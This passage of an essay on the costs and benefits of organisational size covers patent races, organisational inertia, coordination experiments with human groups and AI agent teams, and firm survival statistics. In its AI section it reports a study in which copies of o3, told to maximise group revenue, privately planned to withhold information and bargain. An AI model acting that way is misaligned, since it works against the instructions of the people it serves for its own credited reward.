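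Selling an idea without a patent is much harder. Arrow observed that a buyer can't judge what information is worth until he has seen it, and by then he has it for free. He also saw an advantage for large companies in research, because a company with many small projects can absorb the failures. A small inventor who has staked everything on one project can't, and nobody will insure him, because insurance would weaken his incentive to succeed.

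Gilbert and Newbery also assumed that whoever spends enough on research is sure to succeed. Jennifer Reinganum dropped this assumption in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1983). Let q be the probability that the entrant will get the invention if the incumbent does not. The invention is then worth

$$130-\left[(1-q)\,100+q\,40\right]=30+60q$$

to the incumbent. This is Arrow's 30 when q is 0 and Gilbert and Newbery's 90 when q is 1. The incumbent has more to gain than the entrant only if q is above one half. An incumbent that thinks the entrant has a 30% chance would value the invention at 48, so it might stay out while the entrant goes ahead.

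If the invention is so good that its owner takes the whole market, the entrant would earn 130 and the incumbent nothing. The value to the incumbent becomes 30 + 100q, which is below the entrant's 130 unless the entrant is certain to succeed. This toy version leaves out the timing of the race but agrees with Reinganum's main result that incumbents invest less than challengers when the winner takes enough of the market. Incumbents should therefore be more eager to pre-empt modest improvements than radical ones.

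How much a head start matters depends on how research works. According to *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, the models of the time took one of two extreme forms. An arbitrarily small lead let the leader shut out its rival in models where success was certain and past work counted, while nobody could pull ahead in models where past work had no effect on the current chance of discovery.

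Pre-emption seems to be profitable for some real incumbents. Ceccagnoli studied firms that patent substitutes for their existing technology before competitors can. The practice greatly improved the returns on research for incumbents with more market power and for those facing a threat of entry. The results do not show how many entrants an incumbent fails to notice in time.

### Reliability and rigidity

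An incumbent may want to adopt a new technology and still be unable to change. In 1984 the sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman argued that this inability is a side effect of what made the organisation successful. Customers and investors favour organisations that deliver consistent quality and can explain their decisions. This requires reproducing the same roles and routines day after day, and the better an organisation becomes at that, the harder it is to reorganise. On this view, inertia results from selection, because the less reliable organisations have already failed.

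Suppose there are 50 rigid firms and 50 flexible ones. In an ordinary year, 2% of the rigid firms fail and 6% of the flexible ones do, because the flexible firms make more mistakes. After 20 years, about 33 rigid firms and 15 flexible ones are left. Then a new technology puts half of the rigid firms and a tenth of the flexible ones out of business. The rigid firms still outnumber the flexible ones by about 17 to 13. With these numbers, flexible firms survive at a higher rate in the long run only if such shocks come more often than about every 14 years. A population of firms can therefore be well adapted to normal conditions but very vulnerable to rare changes.

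Hannan, Pòlos and Carroll (2004), in *The evolution of inertia*, later proved a version of this. In a closed population of organisations, the median level of inertia rises over time. Selection for inertia is stronger when the parts of an organisation depend on each other in more intricate ways, and when those dependencies are harder to see. But real industries are not closed, and new firms can bring back the flexibility that selection has removed. This would fit the cases in which Clayton Christensen, and Rebecca Henderson with Kim Clark, found established firms losing to newcomers.

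Learning can make an organisation rigid even without selection. In *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, March (1991) distinguished exploitation (refining what already works) from exploration (trying things that might not work). Exploitation produces good results sooner and more reliably, so an organisation that learns from its results tends to do more and more of it. March concluded that this is effective in the short run but can be self-destructive in the long run.

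One of March's models shows how agreement can come too early. The world is a list of facts, each either 1 or −1. Each employee and the organisation's official code have a belief, or no opinion, about each fact. In every period, employees who disagree with the code adopt its view with some probability, while the code moves towards the views of employees who have been right more often than it has. If 90% of dissenters adopt the code's view each period, only one in a hundred is left after two periods, and the code has had almost no time to learn from them. If 10% do, 35 in a hundred are left after ten periods. March found that slower conformity left the organisation with more accurate beliefs in the end. The handicap comes from uniformity and not directly from size, so a large organisation could avoid some of it by tolerating dissent.

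His other model concerns competitions in which only first place counts. Suppose an incumbent has refined its methods so well that it always scores 105, while its rivals' scores average 100 with a standard deviation of 10. The incumbent beats a single rival 69% of the time. With ten rivals, it comes first only 2.5% of the time, even though it is better on average than each of them, because at least one will very likely score above 105.

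### Growth by taking products from others

New firms can displace incumbents that are neither slow nor badly managed. In Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt's growth theory, new products and firms continually displace old ones, a process called creative destruction. According to VoxEU (2025), their models inspired other economists, including Klette and Kortum, to connect growth theory with data on individual firms.

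*Innovating Firms and Aggregate Innovation* (Klette and Kortum, 2002) models a firm as a collection of product lines. The firm gains a line when its research improves on another firm's product, and loses one when another firm improves on one of its products. A firm with n lines gains new ones at the rate λn and loses them at the rate μn, so its expected proportional growth rate is λ − μ whatever its size. This is the k = 1 case of the growth rule. Since every lost line goes to another firm, μ equals λ plus the rate at which entrants take over lines.

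Suppose λ is 8% a year and entrants take over 2% of lines, so μ is 10%. A firm with ten lines can expect to gain 0.8 and lose 1 in the first year. After 20 years it will have 6.7 lines on average, and the chance that it has disappeared is 3%. For a firm that starts with one line, the chance is 71%. Large firms survive much longer because they have more lines to lose, even though the model doesn't make them better at research or at defending their products.

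Among real companies, research spending as a share of revenue has little to do with size. The model reproduces this, but only by assuming that a firm's capacity for research grows in step with its number of products. Akcigit and Kerr extended the model so that firms of different sizes can pursue different types of innovation.

A model with pre-emption gives the opposite result. In 2001, Denicolò added Gilbert and Newbery's mechanism to a model of long-run growth. In Kiedaisch's later model, which builds on Denicolò's, incumbents do all the research in equilibrium and stay in the lead. As evidence of persistence, he notes that the firms among the 200 largest spenders on research in 1976 still accounted for more than half of the top 200's spending in 2003. That doesn't rule out Klette and Kortum's model, because with the numbers above, a group of incumbents would still have 58% of its product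 lines after 27 years, despite continually losing ground to entrants.

The entry of new firms matters more in the long run than these slow changes suggest. Without it, the average incumbent would neither grow nor shrink, but some would lose their last product line by bad luck and no firm would replace them. With a limited number of lines, one firm would eventually own them all, even if it had never had an advantage over the others.

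## Experiments with growing teams of people and of AI agents

The models in the previous section assume that some of a firm's costs rise faster than its size, and their conclusions depend on how much faster. Experiments with teams of different sizes can measure how fast some of these costs rise.

### Groups of people

Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, studied a game in which nobody gains by hurting anyone else. Groups of 14 to 16 students each chose a whole number from 1 to 7 without talking to each other. Each student's pay in dollars depended on her own number and on the lowest number in the group:

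$$\text{pay} = 0.60 + 0.20 \times \text{lowest number} - 0.10 \times \text{own number}$$

If everybody chooses 7, everybody earns $1.30, the most anyone can earn. If everybody chooses 1, they earn $0.70 each. A student who chooses 7 while somebody else chooses 1 earns only $0.10. Choosing a high number is like working hard on a project that moves at the speed of its slowest member.

In the first round, 31% of the students chose 7 and only 2% chose 1. Within a few rounds, the lowest number in every group was 1, and by the tenth round 72% of the students chose 1. When students from these groups later played in fixed pairs, 12 of 14 pairs settled on 7.

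Choosing 7 is riskier in a larger group, even for a student who trusts each of the others. Suppose she thinks that each other person will choose 7 with probability 95% and 1 otherwise. Choosing 7 pays better on average than choosing 1 only if the chance that all the others choose 7 is above 50%. With one partner, that chance is 95%. In a group of 15, it is 0.95^14, or about 49%, so she should choose 1.

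A group can avoid this trap if it grows slowly and newcomers see its earlier results. In *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, Weber (2006) started with pairs, which coordinated easily, and slowly added people until the groups had 12 members. When newcomers had seen the group's earlier results, some of the groups kept choosing high numbers even at 12 members. Groups that started with 12 people fell to the lowest numbers as usual, and so did groups that grew with newcomers who knew nothing of the past. Whether size is a handicap can therefore depend on what an organisation's newer members have learned about the older ones.

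Mergers cause a different problem. In *Cultural Conflict and Merger Failure*, Weber and Camerer (2003) paired a "manager" with an "employee" and gave both the same 16 photographs of offices. In each round, the manager described eight of them so the employee could pick them out in order. Over 20 rounds, the pairs invented their own shorthand, and the time they needed fell from about four minutes to under one. The experimenters then merged pairs, so one manager had to direct both employees. The merged teams were slower, because an employee who had learned one shorthand didn't understand the other. Participants had expected the merged teams to do better than they did, and tended to blame the people from the other pair.

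These experiments isolate single causes, and their rules excluded remedies that real firms have. A manager, for example, could tell everyone to choose 7 and dismiss anyone who didn't. Few real tasks depend entirely on the weakest contribution. The results are better evidence that coordination can fail without any conflict of interest than that it usually fails this way in large firms.

### One AI agent or several

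An AI agent is a language model that works in steps. It uses a tool, such as a web search, then chooses its next step based on the result. A team of agents can consist of copies of one model, which start with the same knowledge and tendencies. If teams of people struggle only because their members differ, teams of copies should not have the same trouble.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with small teams on six kinds of task, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In the four types of team, agents worked separately and pooled their answers, reported to a coordinator, debated with each other, or reported to a coordinator but also had some direct discussion. Each team could use about as many tokens (the fragments of words that language models read and write) in total as the single agent. The table shows average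 success rates.

| Task | One agent | Best type of team | Worst type of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 55% |
| Web research | 32% | 35% | 21% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 66% | 56% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Fixing software | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | 35% | 17% |

Averaged over all tasks and types of team, the teams did 0.3% worse than a single agent, but some did far better and others far worse. Financial analysis is easy to divide, because one agent can study regulatory news while another reads company filings and a third looks at operations. The Minecraft tasks can't be split up in this way. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A team had one agent research the recipe and another check the inventory, which all of them could already see, and then had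 to use tokens to report the results to each other.

The losses matter less for a large organisation than the table suggests, because it can use a single agent wherever teams do badly. Kim and colleagues correctly predicted the best arrangement, with a single agent among the options, in 87% of the cases they had set aside for testing. They also found that extra agents tended to hurt performance when one agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time, but this pattern is not statistically significant once their analysis allows for similarities between results on the same benchmark.

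Most of these teams had only three or four agents. In a smaller test with up to nine, results for Gemini 2.0 Flash peaked at seven agents. With the more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro, teams with a coordinator gained little beyond five agents, and teams that debated peaked earlier. Kim and colleagues counted an average of 7 turns per task for a single agent and 44 for the most elaborate teams, and they project 157 for a team of ten. That projection is unreliable, because even with three agents the number ranged from 11 to 26 depending on whether the agents talked to each other.

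Giving every team the same budget isolates the overhead of coordination, but each agent in a bigger team can then do less reasoning. A company that doubles its staff usually doubles its wage bill too. The experiment is therefore better at testing whether it helps to divide a fixed budget among more agents than whether it helps to add agents and increase the total budget.

### Work that can't be shared out

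The difference between the finance and Minecraft tasks follows a rule that computer engineers have used for decades. Amdahl's law gives the greatest possible speed-up from using s processors when a fraction p of the work can run in parallel:

$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-p)+p/s}$$

If workers can do 90% of a job in parallel, five of them can finish it at most 3.6 times as fast as one. If they can do only half of it in parallel, five can finish it at most 1.7 times as fast, and a million at most twice as fast.

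Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, tested this on teams of one to five copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2. Each team had to complete 20 small programming tasks. In one version, 18 of the tasks were independent, and in another version, 16 depended on each other. The experimenters assigned the tasks beforehand, so the agents had very little to negotiate. Teams gained most when the tasks were independent and almost nothing when most of them had to be done in sequence.

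Even with independent tasks, the typical speed-up of about 2.2 was below the theoretical limit. The shortfall came mainly from GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 was not significantly below the limit. When the agents had to choose their own tasks, they also had problems such as making conflicting changes to the same files.

Amdahl's law limits how fast an organisation can finish one job, but not how many jobs it can do at once. A law firm can't make a trial ten times shorter by hiring ten times as many lawyers, but it can take on ten times as many trials. Amdahl's law would still limit some of a large organisation's power, because research programmes and wars contain long sequences of steps that must happen in order.

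### More copies, but few new opinions

Extra agents can also help by checking each other's answers. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tests teams of one to eight copies of a model, which discuss a question for three rounds. Each agent reads everything the others have written, and the first agent then gives the team's answer. The number of tokens grows with the square of the number of agents, because every agent has to read every other agent's messages.

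Li and colleagues report that accuracy rises and then falls as a team grows, provided the model is large enough. Small versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, did not benefit from teamwork. To check that longer conversations were not the whole cause, the researchers padded every conversation to the same length with meaningless text. On questions about abstract algebra, two copies of the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 then scored 60.8%, four scored 72.6% and eight scored 64.7%.

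This is weak evidence for a peak at four. Each team answered the 17 questions on each subject three times, so the scores represent 31, 37 and 33 correct answers out of 51. A difference of four answers could easily be luck. Drops on some reasoning questions were much larger, though. In one comparison using Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, a team of eight scored 27 percentage points lower than a single agent.

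A larger experiment suggests why the benefits run out. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, named their result after the French engineer Maximilien Ringelmann, who found that people pulling a rope together each pull less hard than they do alone. They ask how many independent opinions a team is worth. If N agents' answers agree with each other to a degree ρ, between 0 and 1, the effective size of the team is

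$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho},\qquad \rho = cN^{-\beta}$$

The number c describes how alike the answers are, and β describes how quickly that likeness fades as the team grows.

- If β is 0, the likeness never fades, and the team can't be worth more than 1/c opinions. With c at 0.5, ten agents are worth 1.8 opinions and a thousand are worth 2.0.
- If β is between 0 and 1, the team's worth keeps rising, but more slowly than its size. With c at 0.4 and β at 0.25, thirty agents are worth about five opinions, and it takes roughly ten times as many agents to double that.
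- If β is 1 or more, the team's worth grows in proportion to its size.

Bertalanič and Fortuna tested teams of up to 30 copies of small models, mostly with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The agents answered a question separately, then read each other's answers and revised their own twice. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, a debating team of any size had an effective size of no more than about 1.8 opinions on hard arithmetic problems and 1.2 on multiple-choice questions. Results from teams of up to five predicted the effective size of teams of up to 30 with an average error of at most 12%.

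Communication between the agents was part of the problem. On the arithmetic questions, 30 agents that each reread only their own earlier answer were worth about six independent opinions. Agents that read answers to unrelated questions did about as well as agents that reconsidered their own answers, so much of the apparent benefit of debate came from a second look.

These figures are easy to misread, because agents that all know the right answer also count as a single opinion. Debate corrected more answers than it spoiled. It is more worrying that the copies tended to get the same questions wrong, whether or not they talked, because a vote can't remove a mistake that nearly all of them share. Teams that mixed three models were less prone to this. An organisation made of copies would start out with the kind of uniformity that handicapped firms in March's model, unless it used different AI models.

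The law is about opinions, however, and most employees are there to do work. If ten copies each translate a different chapter of a book, they produce ten chapters, even if they would all translate a given sentence the same way.

### Copies that don't help each other

Some people expect copies of an AI to avoid the conflicts of interest found in human organisations. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) tested whether copies help each other when they lose nothing by helping. Ten copies of one model played for 20 rounds. Each copy held some of 100 pieces of information and always had two tasks, each requiring four pieces. Copies could ask others for the pieces they lacked and send their own without losing them. The researchers instructed every copy to maximise the group's total revenue, but credited the revenue from each completed task to the copy that submitted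 it.

A simple program that always asked, always shared and always submitted finished work completed 204 tasks. Teams of Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79% of that, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 65%, and OpenAI's o3-mini reached 50%. The more capable o3 reached only 17%. Across the eight models, general ability hardly predicted how well a team did, but eight models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

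To find out what went wrong, Yadav and colleagues automated half of the exchange. When a program answered every request, o3 reached 95% of the maximum, so it could play the game. When a program made all the requests and o3 only had to answer them, it reached 15%. About 39% of o3's recorded private thoughts contained plans to withhold information or bargain with it, compared with none for Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4.

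A bonus of $1,000 for each piece shared, a tenth of the value of a task, nearly tripled o3's output. Explicit instructions to ask, share and submit raised it by 83%. So identical copies with the same instructions can still behave like rivals, but fixing this cost much less than the pay schemes and supervision that human firms use. All eight models date from 2025, and better ones have since replaced them. The game can't show whether the newer models would bargain the same way.

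### Agents trained as an organisation

Most models in these experiments had learned to work alone. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) trained one to work in a team. A "CEO" agent could hire up to eight specialists, all running on the same 120-billion-parameter model. They shared files and a message board. In training, every agent received the same reward, which depended on what the whole organisation achieved before a deadline. The table gives some scores for the trained model. The last column gives the scores of a single agent that had to keep working until it had written as many tokens as the organisation with eight hires.

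| Task | No hires | Up to 2 | Up to 4 | Up to 8 | One agent, same tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional work (JobBench) | 21.4% | 30.3% | 34.2% | 37.0% | 33.0% |
| Mathematical proofs | 23.8% | 43.7% | 45.2% | 39.0% | 38.8% |
| Finance | 38.1% | 42.9% | 42.4% | 42.5% | 43.7% |
| Hard software fixes | 27.5% | 35.3% | 29.4% | 23.5% | 29.4% |
| Command-line tasks | 48.3% | 46.1% | 47.2% | 41.6% | 42.7% |

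With eight hires, the model beat its single-agent version on 12 of 16 benchmarks, and its average score across all 16 was 3.6 percentage points higher. Two models without this training did worse as organisations than as single agents on 12 of the 16, though this may be because the tools were unfamiliar to them. Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, also trained a coordinator to direct other agents. According to the computing company Doubleword, Moonshot reported that this system scored 17.8 points higher than a single agent on a web research benchmark and took less than a quarter of the time.

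Where the Avalon organisation did better than a single agent, giving the single agent the same number of tokens closed about four fifths of the gap. Eight separate agents, with a ninth run of the model to pick the best answer, came within a point of the organisation on average. The organisation's main advantage was speed. It took about a third as long as the single agent with the same number of tokens, and a little over half as long as the eight separate agents. When two companies or armies are racing each other, that speed may matter more than a few extra points.

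Zarov and colleagues also measured coordination directly. It took 12% of the organisation's working time with one specialist and 30% with eight. If every pair of agents had to keep in touch, and each link took 12% of an agent's time, a team of nine would spend 96% of its time coordinating. The agents avoided this by forming a hierarchy. On software projects, the share of hires titled lead engineer rose from about 1% to 11% during training. Other specialists read the lead engineer's work 15 times as often as each other's.

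In a pure hierarchy, the share of time spent on coordination levels off as the team grows, because the average number of links per agent stays below two. Williamson's model of control loss gives another reason to expect trouble in tall hierarchies, because each layer passes on only part of what the top manager wants. The Avalon agents had a partial remedy that human managers lack, since any agent could read any other's complete working record and the CEO did not have to rely on summaries. The experiment had at most nine agents, so it can't show whether this would still help in an organisation with ten layers and more records than anyone has time to read.

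Output also grew more slowly than the number of specialists. The amount of code a team wrote was proportional to the number of specialists to the power 0.41, so a team with eight specialists wrote about 2.3 times as much as a team with one. The exponent was 0.66 on open-ended projects and 0.31 on projects with a fixed specification. Part of the slowdown appears only because the count leaves out the CEO. Even if output were exactly proportional to the size of the whole team, including the CEO, the same method would give an exponent of about 0.73. More lines of code are also not necessarily better.

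Agents trained to work together for a shared reward became less willing to rely on one another. Zarov and colleagues had groups of eight agents play a stag hunt, which resembles the students' number game. Each agent could take a safe payment of four tokens or join a hunt that paid more but failed unless at least six agents joined. During training, the share that joined fell from 98% to 56%. The agents' reasoning showed growing caution about what the others would do, but no increase in openly selfish language.

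In another game, agents could contribute to a common pool. Their contributions fell from 81% to 31% of what they had, then recovered to about half. When agents could punish those who gave too little, contributions stayed between 94% and 97% throughout. The copies needed enforcement to cooperate reliably, much as people often do.

### What a larger swarm costs

Toby Ord's *Swarm scaling* (September 2026) estimates that, on one benchmark, four agents together needed about twice as many tokens as one agent to reach the same score, and sixteen needed about four times as many. If the agents share the work equally and run at the same time, four would finish in about half the time one agent takes, and sixteen in about a quarter.

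On these figures, a swarm's useful work grows with the square root of its size, so sixteen agents do only four times the work of one. If an organisation reinvested that work in more agents, k in the growth rule would be 0.5, and smaller rivals would catch up. But this applies only if all the agents have to work on the same problem. An organisation that gives each agent a separate problem avoids this loss, and its k could be 1.

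Companies use teams of agents despite the cost partly because a single agent can take only so much text into account at once. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, notes that Anthropic's Claude Research tool uses 3.75 times as many tokens with several agents as with one. A single agent would need to keep all those tokens in one long record, and long records can confuse models even when they fit.

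The number of tokens used per agent can be a misleading measure of a team's efficiency, because a low number may only mean that each agent did less. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) had teams of 1 to 32 agents build web applications with the model Kimi K2. Tokens per agent were lowest with about eight agents, which they describe as the most efficient size, but the total number of tokens kept rising as teams grew.

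Idle agents also make the largest controlled test harder to interpret. Dochkina (2026), in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, ran about 25,000 tasks with up to 256 agents. As the teams grew from 8 to 64 agents, the average quality score went from 0.954 to 0.949 out of 1, while token use rose by only 12%. In a separate series, the average score was 0.964 with 64 agents and 0.967 with 256.

So making the teams larger neither hurt nor improved their results. With 256 agents, about 45% chose to do nothing. That series used only the simplest tasks, such as a security review with three to five steps, and an AI judge had already given the smaller teams nearly full marks. Adding 192 people to a five-step review in a human office would not improve it either.

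Dochkina's comparison of team structures is more informative. Sixteen agents that took turns, saw what earlier agents had finished and chose their own roles scored 14% higher than sixteen agents under a coordinator. These agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and results were similar with two other models. The Avalon agents, by contrast, developed more hierarchy as they learned. The studies used different tasks and tools, so there may be no single best way to organise a team of agents. In a test of eight agents, Dochkina found that freedom to choose roles slightly improved the performance of Claude Sonnet 4.6 but worsened that of GLM-5, a weaker model.

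### Newer swarms and longer jobs

Newer models have since overtaken those used in the controlled tests. Kim and colleagues' best models were from 2025, Li and colleagues' were from 2024, and Dochkina's tests of 64 to 256 agents used GPT-4.1-mini. Avalon-M1 is from November 2026, but its developers deliberately chose a model well behind the frontier. Better models could change the results in either direction. They may coordinate better, as Dochkina's results suggest, but they can also do more alone, which leaves less for a team to add on any given task. Teams would then be most useful on harder problems than those tested here.

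Recent projects have used much larger swarms on such problems. Zarov and colleagues note that OpenAI ran around 10,000 agents at once in the group that produced the final proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. Pathways AI describes another case, in 2026, in which 1,200 agents worked together through a message board. AI teams can therefore work with far more than eight or nine agents. But without a run of 1,000 agents with the same total computing for comparison, we can't tell how much the other 9,000 added.

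A test by the coding company Cursor shows how much the performance of AI agents depends on how they are organised. Two versions of Cursor's agent swarm had to build the database program SQLite from its documentation alone, with the same models and time limit. The newer version did better with every model tested. Using Grok 4.5, it passed 80% of a hidden set of tests in four hours, while the older version got out of control and had to stop before its second hour. According to dsebastien's *Cursor Agent Swarms*, strong models planned the work and cheaper ones carried it out.

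Cursor was testing its own product on a single project, and as dsebastien points out, SQLite comes with an unusually thorough set of tests. These let agents find out quickly whether their work is correct, which a government department or a company planning a new product can't do. Published benchmarks also lean towards work that is easy to check. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 7*, lists nine that researchers use to evaluate teams of agents, seven of which were designed for single agents. The benchmarks tend to reward a correct answer to a clear question and leave out much of what managers do, such as deciding which question is worth answering.

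Most of these tasks are also very short, which puts teams at a disadvantage because hiring and planning take time at the start. On health questions that took less than three minutes, the Avalon organisation needed three times as long as a single agent. On research and engineering tasks that lasted up to 12 hours, organisations with two or four hires overtook the single agent after about 25 minutes. But their final lead was only about one percentage point, and the organisation with eight hires never gained a lasting advantage.

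Over months or years, both the benefits and the drawbacks of size could grow. A lasting organisation can build up shared habits, as Weber's growing groups did, and spread the effort of planning over far more work. It can also build up outdated routines and incompatible ways of working, like the merged teams in Weber and Camerer's experiment. Agent teams in these tests usually disbanded when the task ended, before any of this could happen.

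## Statistics on how long large firms stay on top

Unlike teams in a laboratory, firms can last long enough for the benefits and costs of size to build up. Tax, census and stock-market records cover many thousands of firms over decades and give some idea of whether big firms grow faster than small ones.

### Growth by luck

In 1931 Robert Gibrat proposed that a firm's proportional growth does not depend on its size. Under Gibrat's rule, a firm with 10,000 employees is as likely to grow by 5% next year as a firm with 10. This is the growth rule with k = 1 and luck added.

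Luck alone can make a few firms very large. Suppose 1,024 equally capable firms start with 100 employees each, and every decade each firm doubles or halves in size with equal probability. If the outcomes match the odds exactly, the ten largest firms' share of all employees rises from 1% at the start to 10% after 50 years and 35% after a century. By then one firm has doubled ten times and has 102,400 employees.

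With nothing else added, Gibrat's rule leads to a lognormal distribution, in which very small firms are rarer than somewhat larger ones. Axtell (2001), in *U.S. Firm Sizes are Zipf Distributed*, found a different pattern when he counted nearly all American firms with employees in 1997. These are the larger size classes:

| Employees | Firms | As a share of the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 365–1,093 | 14,903 | |
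| 1,094–3,280 | 4,909 | 33% |
| 3,281–9,841 | 1,657 | 34% |
| 9,842–29,524 | 610 | 37% |
| 29,525–88,573 | 178 | 29% |
| 88,574–265,720 | 48 | 27% |
| 265,721–797,161 | 6 | 13% |
| More | 0 | 0% |

Each time size triples, the number of firms falls to roughly a third. In the published version of the paper, Axtell states the rule as

$$\Pr(\text{size} > s) \propto \frac{1}{s}$$

which is called a Zipf distribution. Earlier researchers had often used stock-market data, which covered about 11,000 of the country's 5.5 million firms and missed most of the small ones.

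Gibrat's rule can produce this pattern if firms have a minimum size and new small firms replace those that close. Suppose a firm's size relative to the economy doubles in a decade with probability 1/3 and halves with probability 2/3. Its expected relative size then stays the same, because 1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 1. If there are N firms of a given size, N/3 of them double each decade. The number of firms at each size is stable only if N/3 firms of twice that size also halve. Two thirds of the firms at the larger size halve, so there must be N/2 of them. The number of firms therefore halves with each doubling of size.

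So the American data fit a k of about 1, but they are not strong evidence for it. In *Firm Sizes* (2006), Axtell reports that firms in a leading random-growth model fluctuate quite differently from real ones. A later Census Bureau working paper is titled *Heavy Tailed, but not Zipf*. The table also has fewer firms at the very top than expected, with six in a class where repeatedly dividing 1,657 by three would give about 20. The largest firms may face a handicap, but the size of the American market or its competition laws could also explain the shortfall.

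Real firms depart from Gibrat's rule in other ways. Large firms grow more steadily than small ones. A large firm sells many products, so good luck with one can make up for bad luck with another. Amaral and his co-workers (2001) found that the spread of growth rates falls with size according to a power law, and that the same kind of law describes national economies. Small firms close more often, but young firms that survive tend to grow fast. These two differences partly cancel out, so a study of survivors alone will overstate how fast small firms grow as a group.

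### How long firms survive

*The mortality of companies* (Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues, 2015) analysed 26,561 companies that reported sales on North American stock markets between 1950 and 2009. It found that half of companies entering the records disappear within about ten years. Estimates of this period range from 7.0 to 11.9 years, and the lowest is probably too low because it leaves out companies still in the records when they ended.

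A company's chance of disappearing in a given year barely depended on its age. One listed on the stock market for 40 years was about as likely to disappear as one listed for ten. Inertia may still build up with age, as Hannan and Freeman's theory suggests, if experience and savings make up for it, but the records show only their combined effect.

However, a company can disappear without failing. Daepp and colleagues count a company as dead when it stops reporting sales. A company that is bought usually stops publishing its own accounts, so it counts as dead even if all its factories keep running under the buyer's name. Mergers and acquisitions made up 45% of the deaths, while bankruptcy and liquidation together made up 8%.

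This definition works for measuring how long companies stay independent, but it can mislead anyone who wants to know whether power lasts. If a large firm buys ten rivals, the records show ten deaths, even though the buyer has more resources than before. The death rate can therefore be high while a few firms absorb the rest.

Companies that were larger when they joined the stock market lasted longer, but size gives less protection than some models imply. Garcia-Macia, Hsieh and Klenow (2019), in *How Destructive is Innovation?*, used census data on private American firms outside farming from 1983 to 2013. About 6% of firms with above-average employment disappeared each year, compared with about 8% of smaller firms. The larger firms were on average 16 times the size of the smaller ones. If they had 16 times as many products, and rivals took these one at a time as in Klette and Kortum's model,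 almost none of the larger firms would have disappeared. Garcia-Macia and colleagues infer that many firms are large because they have better products, not because they have many more of them. A large firm that depends on one excellent product can still go out of business if a rival takes that product's market.

The chance of disappearing probably does fall for the very oldest firms. At a constant 10% a year, only about one company in 22,000 would last a century, and practically none would last two. Daepp and colleagues point out that a constant rate seems to conflict with the existence of companies in Japan and Europe that have lasted for hundreds of years. They also found 160 companies that reported sales in all 60 years of their data.

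Start-ups seem to last longer than they used to. *On the Mortality of Companies* (2022) compares American start-ups from 1994 onwards with those of 1947–1954 and finds that the earlier ones disappeared faster. The two datasets come from different sources, so some of the difference may reflect different counting methods.

### How long leaders stay ahead

A firm can survive for a century without leading its market for most of that time. Economists have long debated whether market leaders usually keep their position for long, but they had no agreed standard for what counts as long. In *Market Share Dynamics and the ‘Persistence of Leadership’ Debate*, Sutton (2004) proposed comparing how long leaders actually stay on top with how long they would stay there by chance.

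Even when market shares change at random, leaders stay in place for longer than most people expect. Suppose a leader has 30% of a market and the runner-up has 20%, and the gap between them changes at random by about two percentage points a year. The runner-up then has about a one-in-five chance of drawing level at some point in the next 15 years, and about a one-in-two chance within 60 years.

Sutton collected market shares for 45 Japanese manufacturing industries from the 1970s to 1999. Takeovers were so rare in Japan that only one merger involved leading firms. He found that proportional changes in a firm's market share shrink with the square root of that share, so a 40% share is about half as volatile, proportionally, as a 10% share.

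Sutton used each industry's own volatility to simulate how often the runner-up would overtake the leader. In one set of simulations, this happened within 15 years in an average of 14.7 of the 45 industries, compared with 11 in reality. Chance could easily produce that difference, but when he repeated the exercise from four different starting years, the real number fell outside the range expected from chance in two of them.

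He also looked at 18 industries in which the top two firms had drawn level early enough to leave time for a second crossing. If only chance were at work, the firms should have crossed again during the second half of the remaining years in nine of these industries, but they did so in five. Leaders therefore seem to last somewhat longer than they would by chance, and Sutton's published version (2007) concludes that this is true of at least some industries. No newcomer overtook a leader in any of the 45 industries.

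Industries differ widely around these averages. Makers of cash registers and makers of margarine both kept bringing out new products. Market shares swung widely in cash registers as one firm after another gained a technical advantage, but they hardly moved in margarine because rivals quickly copied every success. Imitation usually helps followers catch up, but in margarine it also protected the leaders.

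In the late 1970s, Japanese brewers competed by introducing new bottles and cans, with almost no effect on market shares. Then Asahi, the fourth-largest brewer, brought out a "dry" beer. Its rivals were slow to respond, and Asahi rose to second place. Sutton doubts that an outsider could have predicted whether new packaging or dry beer would shift market shares, since much depended on what each brewer believed about the others' chances.

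### A century of rising concentration

Even if individual leaders come and go, large firms as a group may be gaining ground. Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann (2024), in *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration*, used American tax statistics to estimate how much of all corporate assets belongs to the largest 1% of corporations:

| Sector | 1930s | 1970s | 2010s |
|---|---|---|---|
| All corporations | 72% | 85% | 97% |
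| Manufacturing | 67% | 85% | 95% |
| Services | 46% | 57% | 87% |
| Retail and wholesale trade | 49% | 54% | 86% |
| Agriculture | 33% | 31% | 47% |

The share of the top 0.1% rose even more, from 47% in 1931 to 88% in 2018. Sales are less concentrated than assets, but the top 1%'s share of sales also rose, from 60% in 1959 to 80% in 2018.

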